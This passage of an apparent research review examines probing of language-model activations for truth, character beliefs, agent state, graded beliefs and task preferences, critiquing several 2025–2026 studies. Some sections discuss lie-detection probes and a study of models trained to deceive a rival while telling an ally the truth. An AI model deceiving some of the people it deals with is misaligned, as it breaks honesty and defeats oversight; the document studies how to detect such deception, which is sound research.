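Ying and colleagues argue that the failures don't rule out a general truth direction, since a probe trained on all the domains together works in all of them. They propose that models contain truth directions of every degree of generality, from ones that work in all domains to ones that work in only one. To find both extremes, they used a form of iterated projection. The first direction they extracted from all the data together had accuracies ranging from 85% on logical statements to 100% on an insider trading scenario.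 After removing the general directions, they found others that were accurate in one domain and close to chance elsewhere.

There is good evidence for directions that work in only one domain, but the evidence for a shared representation is weaker than it looks. A probe trained on several domains can succeed by adding unrelated signals together. Suppose each activation consists of two numbers. For factual statements, the first number is 1 if the statement is true and −1 if it is false, and the second is always 0. For sycophantic answers, the first is always 0, and the second is 1 for an honest answer and −1 for a lie. A probe trained on facts finds the direction (1, 0), which is useless for sycophancy. A probe trained on both finds (1, 1), which classifies every example correctly even though the model represents nothing that the two cases have in common.

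Ying and colleagues mention this possibility to explain why steering with their general direction failed to make a model more truthful. A stricter test is to leave one kind of lie out of the training data and see whether the probe still detects it. The truth probes do badly on this test when sycophancy is left out, scoring 0.62.

To succeed on every set, the joint probe has to track something other than a statement's literal truth, because "Paris is in France" is labeled honest in an ordinary conversation and dishonest when the user has asked for falsehoods.

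### Training data that mixes truth with something else

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) deliberately creates contaminated training data, using models that tell an ally the truth about a yes-or-no fact and deceive a rival. In conversations with the ally, the true answer and the model's answer are the same, so a probe trained only on those conversations can't learn to distinguish the two. In the clearest case, a model trained with rewards to deceive the rival, a probe fitted only to the ally conversations scored close to zero on the rival ones because it predicted what the model would say. A probe fitted to both kinds of conversation recovered the true answer perfectly, which shows that the activations had contained it throughout.

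This failure shows up as a score far below 0.5 on new data. Such a score means that the probe has found a property that correlated positively with truth in the training data but correlates negatively with it in the test data, as happened with the early-layer probes that reversed on negated sentences. A probe for something unrelated to truth will score about 0.5.

Contamination can also come from how researchers set up a comparison. In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) took the activations for 50 science questions with correct answers appended, subtracted the activations for the same questions without answers, and averaged the differences. The differences were very consistent across questions. But when they used the average to choose among four options in new questions, it picked the right one only 26% to 35% of the time in three small models, where guessing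 would get 25%. The direction mostly reflected the presence of an answer. When they subtracted the activations for wrong answers instead, the differences were less consistent, but accuracy rose to between 45% and 67%. Consistency across examples is therefore poor evidence that a direction represents the intended property.

### Answers the model has not worked out

The early layers of a model can't represent whether a statement is true if working that out takes many layers. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, the truth of statements about one or two cities was readable in the early to middle layers of Llama-3.1-8B. The truth of sums such as "37 + 15 = 52", and of statements about how many of five listed cities are in Germany, became readable only in much later layers. Similarly, in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, a fact that the prompt stated outright was readable by layer 4,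 but one that the model had to infer was readable only much deeper.

A probe can fail on a hard task even when the model has computed the answer. A probe trained on counting statements about two cities had an AUROC of only 0.57 on similar statements about five. A probe trained on the five-city statements reached 0.82, so the activations contained the answer and the first probe used the wrong direction. The two-city version allows a shortcut, because a model can check each city separately without keeping a count.

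In arithmetic, by contrast, probes trained on sums with two operations had an AUROC below 0.65 on sums with three. When the prompt asked whether the statement was correct, even a probe trained on three-operation sums had an AUROC of only 0.59 on new three-operation sums. Perhaps the model never worked out these answers, but the researchers didn't check whether the models could answer the questions, and the harder statements were also longer.

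Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, compared probes with the model's own output. They described an ant's moves on a grid and asked Qwen3-0.6B whether the ant ended at a given position. Each false position was the true end point of another path, so the position alone could not reveal the answer. They measured the output by its margin, the model's score for "YES" minus its score for "NO".

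With four to six moves, the margin had an AUROC of 0.54 and the probe 0.58. Both are close to chance, as one would expect if the model had stopped tracking the ant. With two or three moves, the margin reached only 0.59 while the probe reached 0.70, so the model seems to have partly computed the answer but used little of it.

### Asking the model to judge

Most truth probes read the activation after a bare statement, without asking the model to evaluate it. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* compared this with a prompt that first asks "Is the following correct?" For simple facts, the two prompts gave nearly perpendicular directions in the early and middle layers. Plain cosine similarity can make similar probes look unrelated, so how well probes transfer between prompts is better evidence. Probes trained on bare facts did much worse at some layers when the prompt included the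 question, while probes for arithmetic were less affected.

The question also helped some probes generalize. A probe trained on two-operation sums transferred weakly to facts about cities without the question, but reached an AUROC of 0.96 when it was included. Asking for a verdict may lead the model to compute the same kind of verdict for sums and cities, which it would otherwise process differently.

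These probes may be detecting the word the model is about to write rather than truth. Prompts that asked for "TRUE or FALSE" and prompts that called for a yes or no gave similar directions, so the probes weren't detecting one specific word. They could still be detecting that the model is about to agree. To separate agreement from truth, researchers could ask "Is the following incorrect?", so that the right answer to a true statement is "no".

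### Fictional and invented statements

*Representational and Behavioral Stability of Truth in Large Language Models* (Dies, Maynard and colleagues, 2025) compared two types of statements that are neither true nor false of the real world. Fictional statements concern things a model has probably read about, such as the location of the cartoon town Bikini Bottom. Invented statements use made-up words, as in "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates." The study covered 16 models and three domains: cities, medicines and word definitions.

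For each model, Dies and colleagues first trained a probe to separate true statements from everything else. They then relabelled the invented statements as true, retrained the probe, and counted how many genuinely true statements it no longer accepted. They call these retractions. They did the same with the fictional statements and, as a control, with random vectors whose distribution matched the activations. In a separate test without probes, they put 100 invented or fictional statements in the prompt and counted how many true statements the model itself stopped calling true. The figures are percentages of all the true statements tested, over all 16 models:

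| | Probe, invented | Probe, fictional | Probe, random vectors | Prompt, invented | Prompt, fictional |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 2.1% | 0.4% | 1.8% | 36.3% | 26.1% |
| Medicines | 4.5% | 0.6% | 0.9% | 27.1% | 24.6% |
| Word definitions | 32.7% | 4.1% | 2.6% | 21.4% | 18.4% |

Invented statements caused more retractions than fictional ones in every comparison. Dies and colleagues conclude that unfamiliar content destabilises a model's beliefs more than familiar fiction does.

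The probe results support the narrower claim that activations for invented statements lie close to those for some true ones. Relabelling changes only the probe, so a retraction can't be a change in the model's beliefs. The effect is strong for word definitions, where the models may know the rarer real words little better than the made-up ones. Even before the relabelling, the probes classified only 70% of true definitions as true, compared with 94% of true statements about cities. For cities, the invented statements had barely more effect than random vectors.

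The prompt results do concern the models' behaviour, and the raw percentages understate the effect. The models initially called only 61% of the true city statements true. They stopped calling 59% of those true when invented statements came before the question, and 43% when fictional statements did. But these tests have no control comparable to the random vectors. A hundred ordinary true sentences before the question might also have changed many answers, so it is unclear how much of the effect comes from fiction or invention.

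### Probes against the model's own output

A probe may transfer well and still add nothing to what the model's output shows. Armstrong and colleagues, however, reported that activations gave much more accurate answers than outputs did. They tested five models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on ARC-Challenge, a science test. Choosing answers with a direction derived from 50 labelled questions gave 45% to 80% accuracy, while choosing among the same options by log-probability gave 35% to 48%. On TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, accuracy was 72% to 81% with the direction and 29% to 40% with log-probabilities.

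The baseline was weak because it scored each option by the average log-probability of its words, without showing the model the other options. A correct option could therefore score low because of its wording. If the question asks for the star nearest to Earth and the correct option is "our own Sun", the model may be certain of the answer but give most of the probability to "the Sun". Wording matters much less when the model sees all the options labelled with letters and picks a letter, so that would be a fairer comparison.

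The especially large gain on TruthfulQA may have little to do with hidden knowledge. The right answers in TruthfulQA often reject a popular belief, so a direction fitted to 50 of its questions could favour answers that sound cautious. In the three smallest models, a direction fitted to ARC-Challenge raised TruthfulQA scores by only 5 to 13 points, while one fitted to TruthfulQA raised them by about 40. Comparing the TruthfulQA direction with a classifier given only the text of the answers would help settle this.

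Villuri and colleagues show how a model can appear to have knowledge that its answers don't reflect. They gave Qwen3-0.6B a list of premises and a candidate conclusion and asked whether the conclusion followed. Half of the 1,200 conclusions were valid, and the other half had a single change that made them invalid. The model answered "YES" every time, but a probe distinguished valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.96 on logical structures that weren't in the probe's training data.

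But the margin between the model's scores for "YES" and "NO" had an AUROC of 0.89. The model gave valid conclusions larger margins, but its answer never changed because every margin was positive, with an average 4.6 standard deviations above zero. Moving the cut-off from zero to a better value raised accuracy from 50% to 81% without using activations. The probe added very little in larger models, beating the margin by 0.010 in the 4-billion-parameter version and 0.008 in the 8-billion one.

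The probe's own score also overstates how well it detects whether a conclusion follows from the premises. A probe still reached 0.82 when the researchers removed the premises from the prompt, which made the logic impossible to check, because many of the invalid conclusions were evidently implausible in themselves. The best evidence that the model checked the logic comes from conclusions that used the same words but swapped the roles of two things. On these, the probe reached 0.92 with the premises and only 0.59 without them.

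A fair comparison is even harder when models write their own answers. Villuri and colleagues built a baseline from ten visible features of an answer, including its length and format. For the 4-billion-parameter model, this baseline predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.95, compared with 0.82 for the activations. The model usually failed by writing fragments and half-finished conclusions, which are easy to see in the text.

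These results fit poorly with the 40% average advantage that Gekhman and colleagues found for probes over output probabilities. However, they asked open factual questions, while the logic task allowed only "YES" or "NO". It is unclear how much of that advantage would remain over a baseline built from the answer's visible features.

A more basic reason why probes for correctness add so little may be that a model can produce an answer without representing whether it matches the world. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) compared a probe on activations with predictions based only on features of the prompt, such as the type of question. For predicting whether the model's answer would be correct, the probe was at most 3 points more accurate than the best of these predictions, and for questions about obscure subjects it was 2.5 points less accurate. By contrast,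 the model itself determines whether it refuses a question or makes up an answer, so its activations must encode that choice somewhere.

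## Probing for beliefs about situations, other agents and probabilities

Researchers use truth probes to find representations that separate true sentences from false ones, but many beliefs are not judgments about whether a sentence is true. A reader of a detective story keeps track of what each character knows. A visitor to an unfamiliar building has a rough idea of where they are, and may be surer of the floor than of the corridor. Researchers have also probed language models for counterparts of these beliefs. The main difficulty is that the answer usually appears in the prompt or follows from it by a simple rule, so a probe can succeed by detecting the content of the text, whether or not the model uses that content as a belief.

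### What a story character believes

In a story used by Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024), a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in one version and misses it in the other. Each version ends with a statement about what the pitcher contains, which gives four cases:

| | Noor sees the swap | Noor misses the swap |
|---|---|---|
| "The pitcher contains almond milk" | True, and Noor believes it | True, but Noor doesn't believe it |
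| "The pitcher contains oat milk" | False, and Noor doesn't believe it | False, but Noor believes it |

Zhu and colleagues trained two logistic probes on each attention head of Mistral-7B-Instruct, one to predict whether the statement was true and one to predict whether Noor believed it. The truth probes were accurate on many heads. The belief probes did no better than guessing on most heads, but they exceeded 80% accuracy on a group of heads in the middle layers.

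The four cases are a good control, because a probe that detects only truth gets Noor's belief right half the time. A linear probe given both whether the statement is true and whether Noor saw the swap could classify at most three of the four cases correctly. The heads where probes score above 80% therefore probably represent the combination of the two facts, which the text never states. The design doesn't exclude a shallow rule, such as picking the first milk in the story whenever the words "does not see" appear.

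Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025), in *Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations*, ran a similar test on the residual streams of 12 models from the Llama-2 and Pythia families. Probes decoded truth within the story with 95% accuracy even in a model with 70 million parameters. The character's belief was harder to decode, but accuracy rose with model size. It reached about 80% in Llama-2-13B and about 60% in Pythia-12B, which had much less training data. Post-training improved accuracy in the smaller models, by up to 29 points in Llama-2-7B and 26 in Pythia-6.9B, but made little difference in Llama-2-70B.

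Probes trained on shuffled labels did no better than chance, and probes that used only the leading principal components kept most of their accuracy. Bortoletto and colleagues conclude that the representations are structured and don't come from spurious correlations. The two controls don't fully support this conclusion, because a probe that relied on the words "does not see" would pass both.

Small changes to the prompt generally lowered accuracy on the character's belief. Specifying that the statement referred to the end of the story lowered it, though this should have helped, and so did adding ten random tokens or an irrelevant statement from another story. Accuracy on truth stayed at around 95% or higher. Accuracy on the character's belief improved only when the prompt also included what the character believed at the start, which puts part of the answer in the text.

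Both teams also steered their models. Zhu and colleagues found that steering along the direction for Noor's belief had almost no effect on Mistral's answers. Steering along a direction for "the character believes this and it is false" raised accuracy from 33% to 66% on questions about false beliefs, but lowered it from 95% to 85% on questions about true ones. Bortoletto and colleagues got larger gains using the average difference between activations for right and wrong answers, which they interpret as a direction for taking another agent's perspective. However, steering with this difference also raised Llama-2-13B's accuracy from 52% to 85% on questions where the character's belief matched the facts, and improved answers about stories in which nothing relevant changed, as a direction for correct answers in this format would.

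### Stored beliefs and looked-up beliefs

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, found that Llama-3-70B-Instruct looks up a character's belief when a question requires it. A successful probe therefore may not mean that the model has stored a belief at the token where the probe reads. In the paper's stories, two characters each fill a container with a drink, and the model has to say what one of them believes a container holds. The researchers copied the activation at the last token from a run on one story into a run on another.

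In one example, the first story mentions beer and then coffee, and the right answer is coffee. In the second story, the right answer is tea, the first drink mentioned there. Copying the second story's activation into the model's run on the first story after layer 56 made the model answer "tea", so by then the activation contained the drink itself. Copying it between layers 34 and 52 made the model answer "beer", the first drink in the first story. In those layers, the activation contained something like "the first drink", which the model then used to retrieve the drink from the current story. If the story stated that one character could see the other, the model used a further lookup to add what the observed character had done.

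Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, give a clear example of information that a probe can decode but that doesn't have the role it appears to have. Their prompts have the form "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red", and the model then completes a sentence about what Anna thinks or what is true. Because the two colours differ and the clauses come in random order, the model can't succeed by copying the only colour mentioned or by repeating the last one.

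A linear probe on the activation at the colour word distinguished the colour Anna believed from the real colour with perfect accuracy. Steele and colleagues found a small subspace that controlled the colour in answers about Anna, but it controlled answers about reality too, with 87% to 95% of its full effect across three models. The probe had therefore presumably detected traces of earlier words such as "believes", rather than a tag for belief.

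The model's choice between belief and reality depended on two other subspaces of its activations at the end of the question. Removing the first from OLMo-2-7B cut accuracy on questions about Anna's belief from 96% to zero, and removing the second cut accuracy on questions about reality from 100% to 2%. Removing a random subspace of the same size had almost no effect. The prompts come from a few short templates, so models may handle ordinary prose differently.

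### Where an agent is

The model attributes beliefs to Noor and Anna, but when it acts as an agent, its own beliefs about its situation should matter. *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies the model gpt-oss-20b playing a game on a nine-by-nine grid, where it must collect a key, pass through a locked door and reach a goal. At each step, the prompt shows the whole grid as text and states whether the agent has the key, but includes no earlier moves. The model writes out its reasoning and then chooses left, right, up or down. The data cover 200 games and 3,194 decisions, all on one layout with 39 open cells.

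The researchers probed for which cell the agent was in, whether the agent had the key and whether the door was open. One set of probes used activations from the last three tokens of the prompt, before any reasoning, and another used activations from the last three tokens of the reasoning. The probes for the key and door were linear, while those for the cell were small neural networks.

A task state is a combination of cell, key status and door status, and 142 combinations are possible. Okcu and colleagues trained the probes on 80% of the states and tested them on the rest. Agents revisit states, so a random split of decisions would have put the same states in both sets. Splitting by state prevents this, but a test cell may still appear in training with a different key or door status. Because there was only one layout, the results don't show whether the probes would work on a new grid.

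| Accuracy on held-out states | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Has the key | 100% | 89.5% |
| Door is open | 100% | 88.6% |
| Exact cell | 34.8% | 13.1% |
| Within one step of the right cell | 95.5% | 60.8% |

Guessing would find the exact cell 2.6% of the time, so the activations clearly contain information about location. But the prompt contains all of that information. It also states whether the agent has the key, so 100% accuracy on that question means little.

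The lower accuracy after reasoning doesn't show that the model had become less sure of its position. The reasoning was typically about 1,500 tokens long, and the model could look back at the grid at any time, so the last few activations didn't need to contain the position. Okcu and colleagues also asked the model directly about nearby walls, the key and the door at various points in its reasoning. Its answers became slightly more certain around when it settled on a move, but their accuracy stayed at about 83%.

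### Whether actions fit the decoded beliefs

Judging whether a move fits a belief also requires knowing what the agent values. Okcu and colleagues estimated this with inverse reinforcement learning, which works backwards from choices to values. If $s_a$ is the state that action $a$ leads to from state $s$, and $g$ is the value of a state, their formula for the probability of each move is

$$P(a\mid s)=\frac{e^{g(s_a)}}{\sum_{a'}e^{g(s_{a'})}}$$

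The value $g$ is a weighted sum of the average activations for a state, with the weights chosen to make the model's actual moves most probable. For example, if the model usually goes up from a certain cell, the cell above it should get a higher value than the other neighbours.

The belief-action gap is the expected value of the best move minus the expected value of the move the model made, with both calculated from the decoded belief. Suppose the probe gives a 70% chance that the agent is in cell A and a 30% chance that it is in cell B. Going up is worth 4 from A and 0 from B, while going right is worth 1 from A and 3 from B. The expected value is 2.8 for going up and 1.6 for going right, so an agent that goes right has a gap of 1.2.

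Okcu and colleagues report the average gap rather than the percentage of moves that fit the decoded beliefs. The gap fell from 0.467 before reasoning to 0.268 afterward, and from 0.316 to 0.199 on held-out states. In the 2,465 decisions where every probe was correct, it fell from 0.514 to 0.288, so errors in decoding the state don't explain the drop. They conclude that reasoning can bring actions into line with beliefs without making the beliefs more precise.

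The estimated values are the weak point, because they predicted only 29.2% of held-out moves before reasoning and 45.2% after, compared with 25% for guessing among four moves. A large gap could therefore mean that the model acted against its own values or that the estimate of those values was poor. The researchers also fitted the values separately before and after reasoning. Moves after reasoning were easier to fit, which could shrink the gap by itself.

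A control experiment avoids part of this problem. On a different grid with four rooms, the researchers replaced the model's moves with the best moves found by a planning program and fitted the values again. Accuracy rose from 45.4% to 96.0%. The activations therefore contain enough information to identify good moves that the model often fails to make, although the values were fitted using the planner's choices as examples of good moves.

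The direct evidence of a gap is suggestive but limited. In three cases, the model moved into a wall even though it correctly answered, when asked separately, that the way was blocked. In 161 cases, the model switched from favouring a good move to favouring a worse one as it reasoned. In 66 of these, its answers about the walls, key and door were all correct both before and after the switch.

These results don't show that the model uses the decoded position, which the use criterion requires. Steering along a direction associated with a move produced that move in 3.6% of cases, as often as steering along a random direction. But none of the interventions specifically targeted the position, the key or the door. Changing the written reasoning had a much larger effect. When the researchers added a sentence asserting that the model's second-choice move was correct, the model switched to that move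 in 62.5% of cases, even when it had given its first choice a probability of at least 95%.

### Probabilities on a curve

Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) studied graded beliefs in *The Shape of Beliefs*, whereas the beliefs discussed so far have definite right answers. They gave Llama-3.2-1B long lists of numbers drawn from a normal distribution, such as 533, 460, 689, 432. After about 100 numbers, the model's probabilities for the next one closely matched the distribution. The prompt doesn't state the mean $\mu$ or standard deviation $\sigma$, so the model has to infer them.

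The activations at the comma before each new number moved along a smooth curve as $\mu$ rose from 300 to 700 with $\sigma$ fixed at 100. Changing $\sigma$ produced another curve, and changing both produced a curved sheet.

Averaging two distributions shows why a straight line can fail. The average of two normal distributions with means 300 and 700, each with standard deviation 100, has two humps. Its mean is 500, but its standard deviation is $\sqrt{100^2+200^2}\approx 224$. The normal distribution with mean 500 and standard deviation 100 isn't on the straight line between them, so the family of normal distributions forms a curved surface in the space of probabilities, and the activations had a similar shape.

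They didn't have to, because the model computes scores before softmax turns them into probabilities. For a normal distribution, the score for each number $n$ could be

$$\log p(n)=\frac{\mu}{\sigma^2}\,n-\frac{n^2}{2\sigma^2}+\text{constant}$$

With $\sigma$ fixed, the part that depends on $n$ is linear in $\mu$. A model could therefore represent the mean along a straight direction in its scores, so the curve in the activations is an empirical finding about these models. The formula also suggests that $\mu$ and $\sigma$ might not have independent effects, since $\mu$ is divided by $\sigma^2$. When Sarfati and colleagues added the shift for a new mean to the shift for a new standard deviation, the sum failed to predict the activations when both changed.

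On a curve, the direction of "higher" differs from one end to the other. Probes with a separate direction for each mean identified the correct mean with 87% accuracy at the first layer and 99% at the last. But a probe trained to separate means of 300 and 350 worked only on nearby pairs. Steering in a straight line from 300 towards 700 could bring the mean to 500, but it also made the distribution much too wide. Steering along the curve kept the width close to 100.

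If a model's confidence in ordinary claims also lies on a curve, a truth direction fitted to obvious truths and falsehoods may rank a claim to which the model assigns 60% probability above one to which it assigns 70%. This is a conjecture, because the experiment covers only numbers.

It is also unclear whether the curve represents a belief about $\mu$. After 100 numbers with a standard deviation of 100, an observer would know the mean to within about $100/\sqrt{100}=10$, but the next number could still easily be 100 away from it. Sarfati and colleagues measured uncertainty about the next number, which is the model's output, so decoding it from the last layers is close to reading the output itself.

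The model revises its predictions when the evidence changes. After 1,000 numbers from a distribution with mean 300, the mean changed to 700. An observer who assumed the distribution never changes would expect a mean of about 336 after 100 new numbers. The model's predicted mean moved to 700 much faster. Its predicted distribution widened after the switch and took about 300 numbers to narrow again, consistent with the model being temporarily unsure which distribution applied.

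In *Stories in Space*, Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026) looked for similar structure in ordinary prose. After each sentence of a story, they prompted Llama-3.1-8B to rate from 0 to 10 how well emotions such as happiness and sadness described it. Linear probes on activations for the story without the question predicted these ratings with a typical error of about 0.9 points. Sad stories tend to contain sad words, so comparing the probes with a text encoder would show how much of this success comes from vocabulary.

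Emotions that were close together in the ratings were also close together in the activations, with a correlation of 0.92 between the two sets of distances. The correlation was still 0.71 for a set of arbitrary concepts, which means that much of the match isn't specific to emotions. The steering results are better evidence that the model uses these representations. They also show that the directions overlap, because steering towards sadness raised the model's ratings of anger and lowered its ratings of happiness.

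## Predicting preferences from activations

Before training a preference probe, researchers have to estimate the model's utilities, or how much it likes each task, from its own choices. They can't look these up the way they can look up which statements are true when training a truth probe. Gilg and colleagues estimated utilities with a method from *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025).

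### From choices to utilities

Mazeika and colleagues used 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They showed 23 models two descriptions at a time and asked which state the model would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. Because answers can vary, they asked most questions ten times and recorded how often the model picked each option.

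They then fitted a Thurstonian model, named after the psychologist Louis Thurstone. It treats the appeal of option $i$ at any moment as a random draw from a normal distribution with mean $\mu_i$ and standard deviation $\sigma_i$. The mean is the option's utility. The language model picks whichever option has the higher draw, so the probability that it picks $i$ over $j$ is

$$P(i \succ j)=\Phi\left(\frac{\mu_i-\mu_j}{\sqrt{\sigma_i^2+\sigma_j^2}}\right)$$

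where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. Suppose writing a poem has a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.8, and fixing a spreadsheet has a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.6. The means differ by 0.8 and the denominator is $\sqrt{0.64+0.36}=1$, so the model should pick the poem $\Phi(0.8)\approx 79\%$ of the time. If both standard deviations doubled, the utilities would stay the same but the figure would fall to $\Phi(0.4)\approx 66\%$.

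Researchers work in the other direction, from choices to utilities. If the model picked $i$ over $j$ in $k_{ij}$ of $n_{ij}$ tries, they look for the means and standard deviations that maximise

$$\sum_{i,j}\big[k_{ij}\log P(i\succ j)+(n_{ij}-k_{ij})\log(1-P(i\succ j))\big]$$

Testing this model requires overlapping pairs, because many different values would give 79% for a single pair. If every option has the same standard deviation, and the language model picks the poem over the spreadsheet 79% of the time and the spreadsheet over a tax question 79% of the time, it should pick the poem over the tax question about 95% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues found that fitted utilities predicted held-out comparisons better in larger language models. Circular preferences, where a language model prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, made up less than 1% of sampled triples in the largest ones.

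The scale of the utilities is arbitrary, and a utility of zero has no special meaning. Adding 5 to every mean, or doubling all the means and standard deviations, leaves the probabilities unchanged. Researchers therefore usually judge a probe by its correlation with the utilities, which these changes don't affect.

*Brief Explorations in LLM Value Rankings* (Hua, Engels and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a Bradley-Terry model, which replaces $\Phi$ with a logistic function, and adds a term for questions whose wording favours one side.

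A more basic objection is that picking a letter takes the model no effort. *Do LLMs Have Desires* points out that people show what they value by working harder for it, and a model choosing between two options has no chance to do that. Gilg and colleagues partly meet this objection, because their models have to do the task they choose, but the study doesn't measure how hard the models work on it.

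### Showing the options in both orders

A model with no preference between two options still has to answer "A" or "B", and it may default to one letter. In a sample of pairs with no clear winner, GPT-4o often favoured "A" and Claude 3.5 Sonnet strongly favoured "B". If a model that always answers "A" were asked ten times to choose between a parrot and another option, with the parrot always listed as A, it would appear to strongly prefer the parrot. Ten more trials with the options swapped would bring the parrot's share down to 50%, and the fit would then give the two options equal utilities.

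Mazeika and colleagues therefore ask every question with the options in both orders and pool the answers. They interpret always choosing the same letter as a model's way of expressing indifference, because utilities fitted to the pooled answers predicted held-out comparisons much better. This is good evidence for pooling but weaker evidence for the interpretation. Each option has one utility regardless of its position, so pooling would improve the fit even if the habit were a simple bias. The habit can also hide a weak preference, since a model that slightly prefers one option but always answers "A" will look completely indifferent.

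Gilg and colleagues put each pair of tasks in a random order instead. A tendency to choose the first task then adds noise to the utilities but doesn't systematically favour any task.

### A probe for task preferences

Mazeika and colleagues also trained linear probes to predict the mean and variance of each option's utility from activations. At the best layer, the probes came closer to the accuracy of the directly fitted utilities as models got larger. But a probe could do this by detecting what an option is about rather than any evaluation of it.

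To separate the two, Gilg and colleagues collected 6,000 tasks from five sources: real user requests from WildChat, everyday instructions from Alpaca, competition problems from MATH, harmful requests from BailBench, and requests from STRESS-TEST that bring a model's values into conflict. Another language model sorted the tasks into 14 topics. The researchers measured utilities for Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B, then fitted a ridge probe for each model on 4,000 tasks and used the rest to choose the penalty and test the probe.

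The activations come from prompts that contain a single task. The researchers used prompts with two tasks only to measure utilities, so the probe can't read off a choice the model has just made between two options. They also measured the utilities of the test tasks in a separate run. Fitting all the utilities together would have made each test task's utility depend partly on comparisons with the training tasks.

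| | Gemma-3-27B | Qwen-3.5-122B |
|---|---|---|
| Token read | End of the user's turn | Last token before the reply |
| Correlation on new tasks | 0.867 | 0.943 |
| Correlation on unseen topics | 0.834 | 0.872 |

For the last row, Gilg and colleagues trained a probe on 13 of the 14 topics and applied it to the remaining one. They repeated this for every topic and pooled the predictions.

A correlation $r$ is easier to picture as a share of pairs in the right order. If the readouts and utilities are jointly normal, the probe ranks two random tasks in the same order as their utilities with probability

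$$\frac{1}{2}+\frac{\arcsin r}{\pi}$$

For $r=0.867$ this is about 83%, compared with 50% for guessing.

Qwen's probe did better than Gemma's on both tests, but its performance dropped more on topics it wasn't trained on. It explained 89% of the variation in utilities on topics from its training data and 76% on new ones, compared with 75% and 70% for Gemma's probe. More of the Qwen probe's success seems to depend on having been trained on the topic.

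### Comparison with a text encoder

A task's content predicts its utility fairly well. A probe at layer 2 of Gemma already reached a correlation of about 0.6, before the model could have done much processing. To test how well content alone predicts utility, Gilg and colleagues used the same utilities to fit a linear probe to the output of Qwen3-Embedding-8B, an 8-billion-parameter text encoder. The probes on the two language models' activations had higher correlations than the encoder probe and ordered a larger share of pairs correctly. The gap was wider on unseen topics.

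The wider gap matters because an encoder probe can do well on familiar topics just by learning each topic's average utility. If it has seen many coding tasks, it can give new ones a typical coding score, but it can't do this when the researchers leave coding out of the training data. A probe that reads how favourably the model represents a task should be less affected by a missing topic, because it can use the same signal for every topic.

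Still, this test doesn't rule out descriptive features. Harmful requests, legal and security questions, and attempts to manipulate the model count as separate topics, so a probe can learn from two of them that the model dislikes harmful tasks and apply this to the third. Difficulty and length also vary within every topic, and a large language model may represent them better than the encoder does. A probe can also get a high pooled correlation by ranking the topics correctly, even if it is poor at ranking one maths problem against another. A more direct test is to keep the task the same and change how the model evaluates it, as Gilg and colleagues did with persona prompts.

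### Dropping one source of tasks

A task's utility depends on what the model compared it with, so a different mixture of tasks might have led to a different probe direction. Gilg and colleagues checked this by removing one source at a time from the 4,000 training tasks, discarding every comparison that involved a task from that source, and refitting both the utilities and Gemma's probe.

| Source removed | Cosine of new and old directions | Correlation of new and old utilities |
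|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 0.705 | 0.931 |
| MATH | 0.748 | 0.935 |
| STRESS-TEST | 0.801 | 0.974 |
| WildChat | 0.830 | 0.945 |
| BailBench | 0.959 | 0.990 |

The utilities were very stable, but the direction was less stable. Removing Alpaca rotated the direction by about 45 degrees, although two directions that far apart can still rank tasks in nearly the same order.

Removing BailBench made the least difference, which shows that the direction doesn't depend on that one set of openly harmful requests. This is weak evidence that the direction has little to do with harmfulness, because BailBench supplied only 400 of the training tasks, compared with about 1,000 each for WildChat, Alpaca and MATH. Some of the remaining STRESS-TEST tasks also pressed the model to do ethically questionable things.

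### More than one direction

Gilg and colleagues also tested whether other directions in the same activations predict preferences, which the refits don't show. They applied iterated projection, which removes each probe's direction before fitting the next, to Gemma's activations at layer 32. Correlations on new tasks from familiar topics barely fell as they removed more directions, but the average correlation on unseen topics fell sharply once they removed the first.

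For example, suppose one number in the activation represents how favourable a task is, and three others mark it as maths, fiction or harmful. The first probe mostly uses the favourability number. When researchers remove that number, a second probe can still add points for fiction and subtract them for harm. This works almost as well on topics in its training data, but the probe has no basis for scoring coding tasks if that data contained none. Gilg and colleagues give a similar explanation, that the later directions encode topic-specific confounds.

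However, topic can't fully explain the second direction. Under a range of persona prompts, its readout had a median correlation of 0.55 with the model's new utilities, close to the first direction's 0.58. Gilg and colleagues therefore claim that a direction with these properties exists, but not that it is the only one.

### Probes for human ratings

Other researchers train probes on human raters' choices between two replies to the same request, so these probes predict the raters' preferences rather than the model's. The labels often come from HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset of conversations that each have two alternative final replies, with the one a person preferred marked.

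The usual design subtracts the activation for the rejected reply from the activation for the chosen one. Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, turn each pair into two training examples:

$$+\Delta x = x_{\text{chosen}}-x_{\text{rejected}}\ \ (\text{label } 1), \qquad -\Delta x\ \ (\text{label } 0)$$

If the chosen reply has the activation (3,1) and the rejected one (2,2), subtracting in each order gives two examples, (1,−1) with label 1 and (−1,1) with label 0. Without the second example, every label would be 1, and a probe could be right every time by always outputting 1. The subtraction also removes much of what the two replies share, including the topic of the request. Gilg and colleagues' probe could use topic to tell tasks apart, so the problem is harder for these probes.

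Sinha and colleagues nevertheless report high accuracy. Before they trained the models further, a linear probe identified the preferred reply 77% of the time in SmolLM3-3B, 84% in Llama-3.2-3B and 89% in Qwen3-4B. After one kind of preference training, accuracy rose to between 92% and 97%. The preference labels come from UltraFeedback, a dataset of ratings by an AI system rather than by people.

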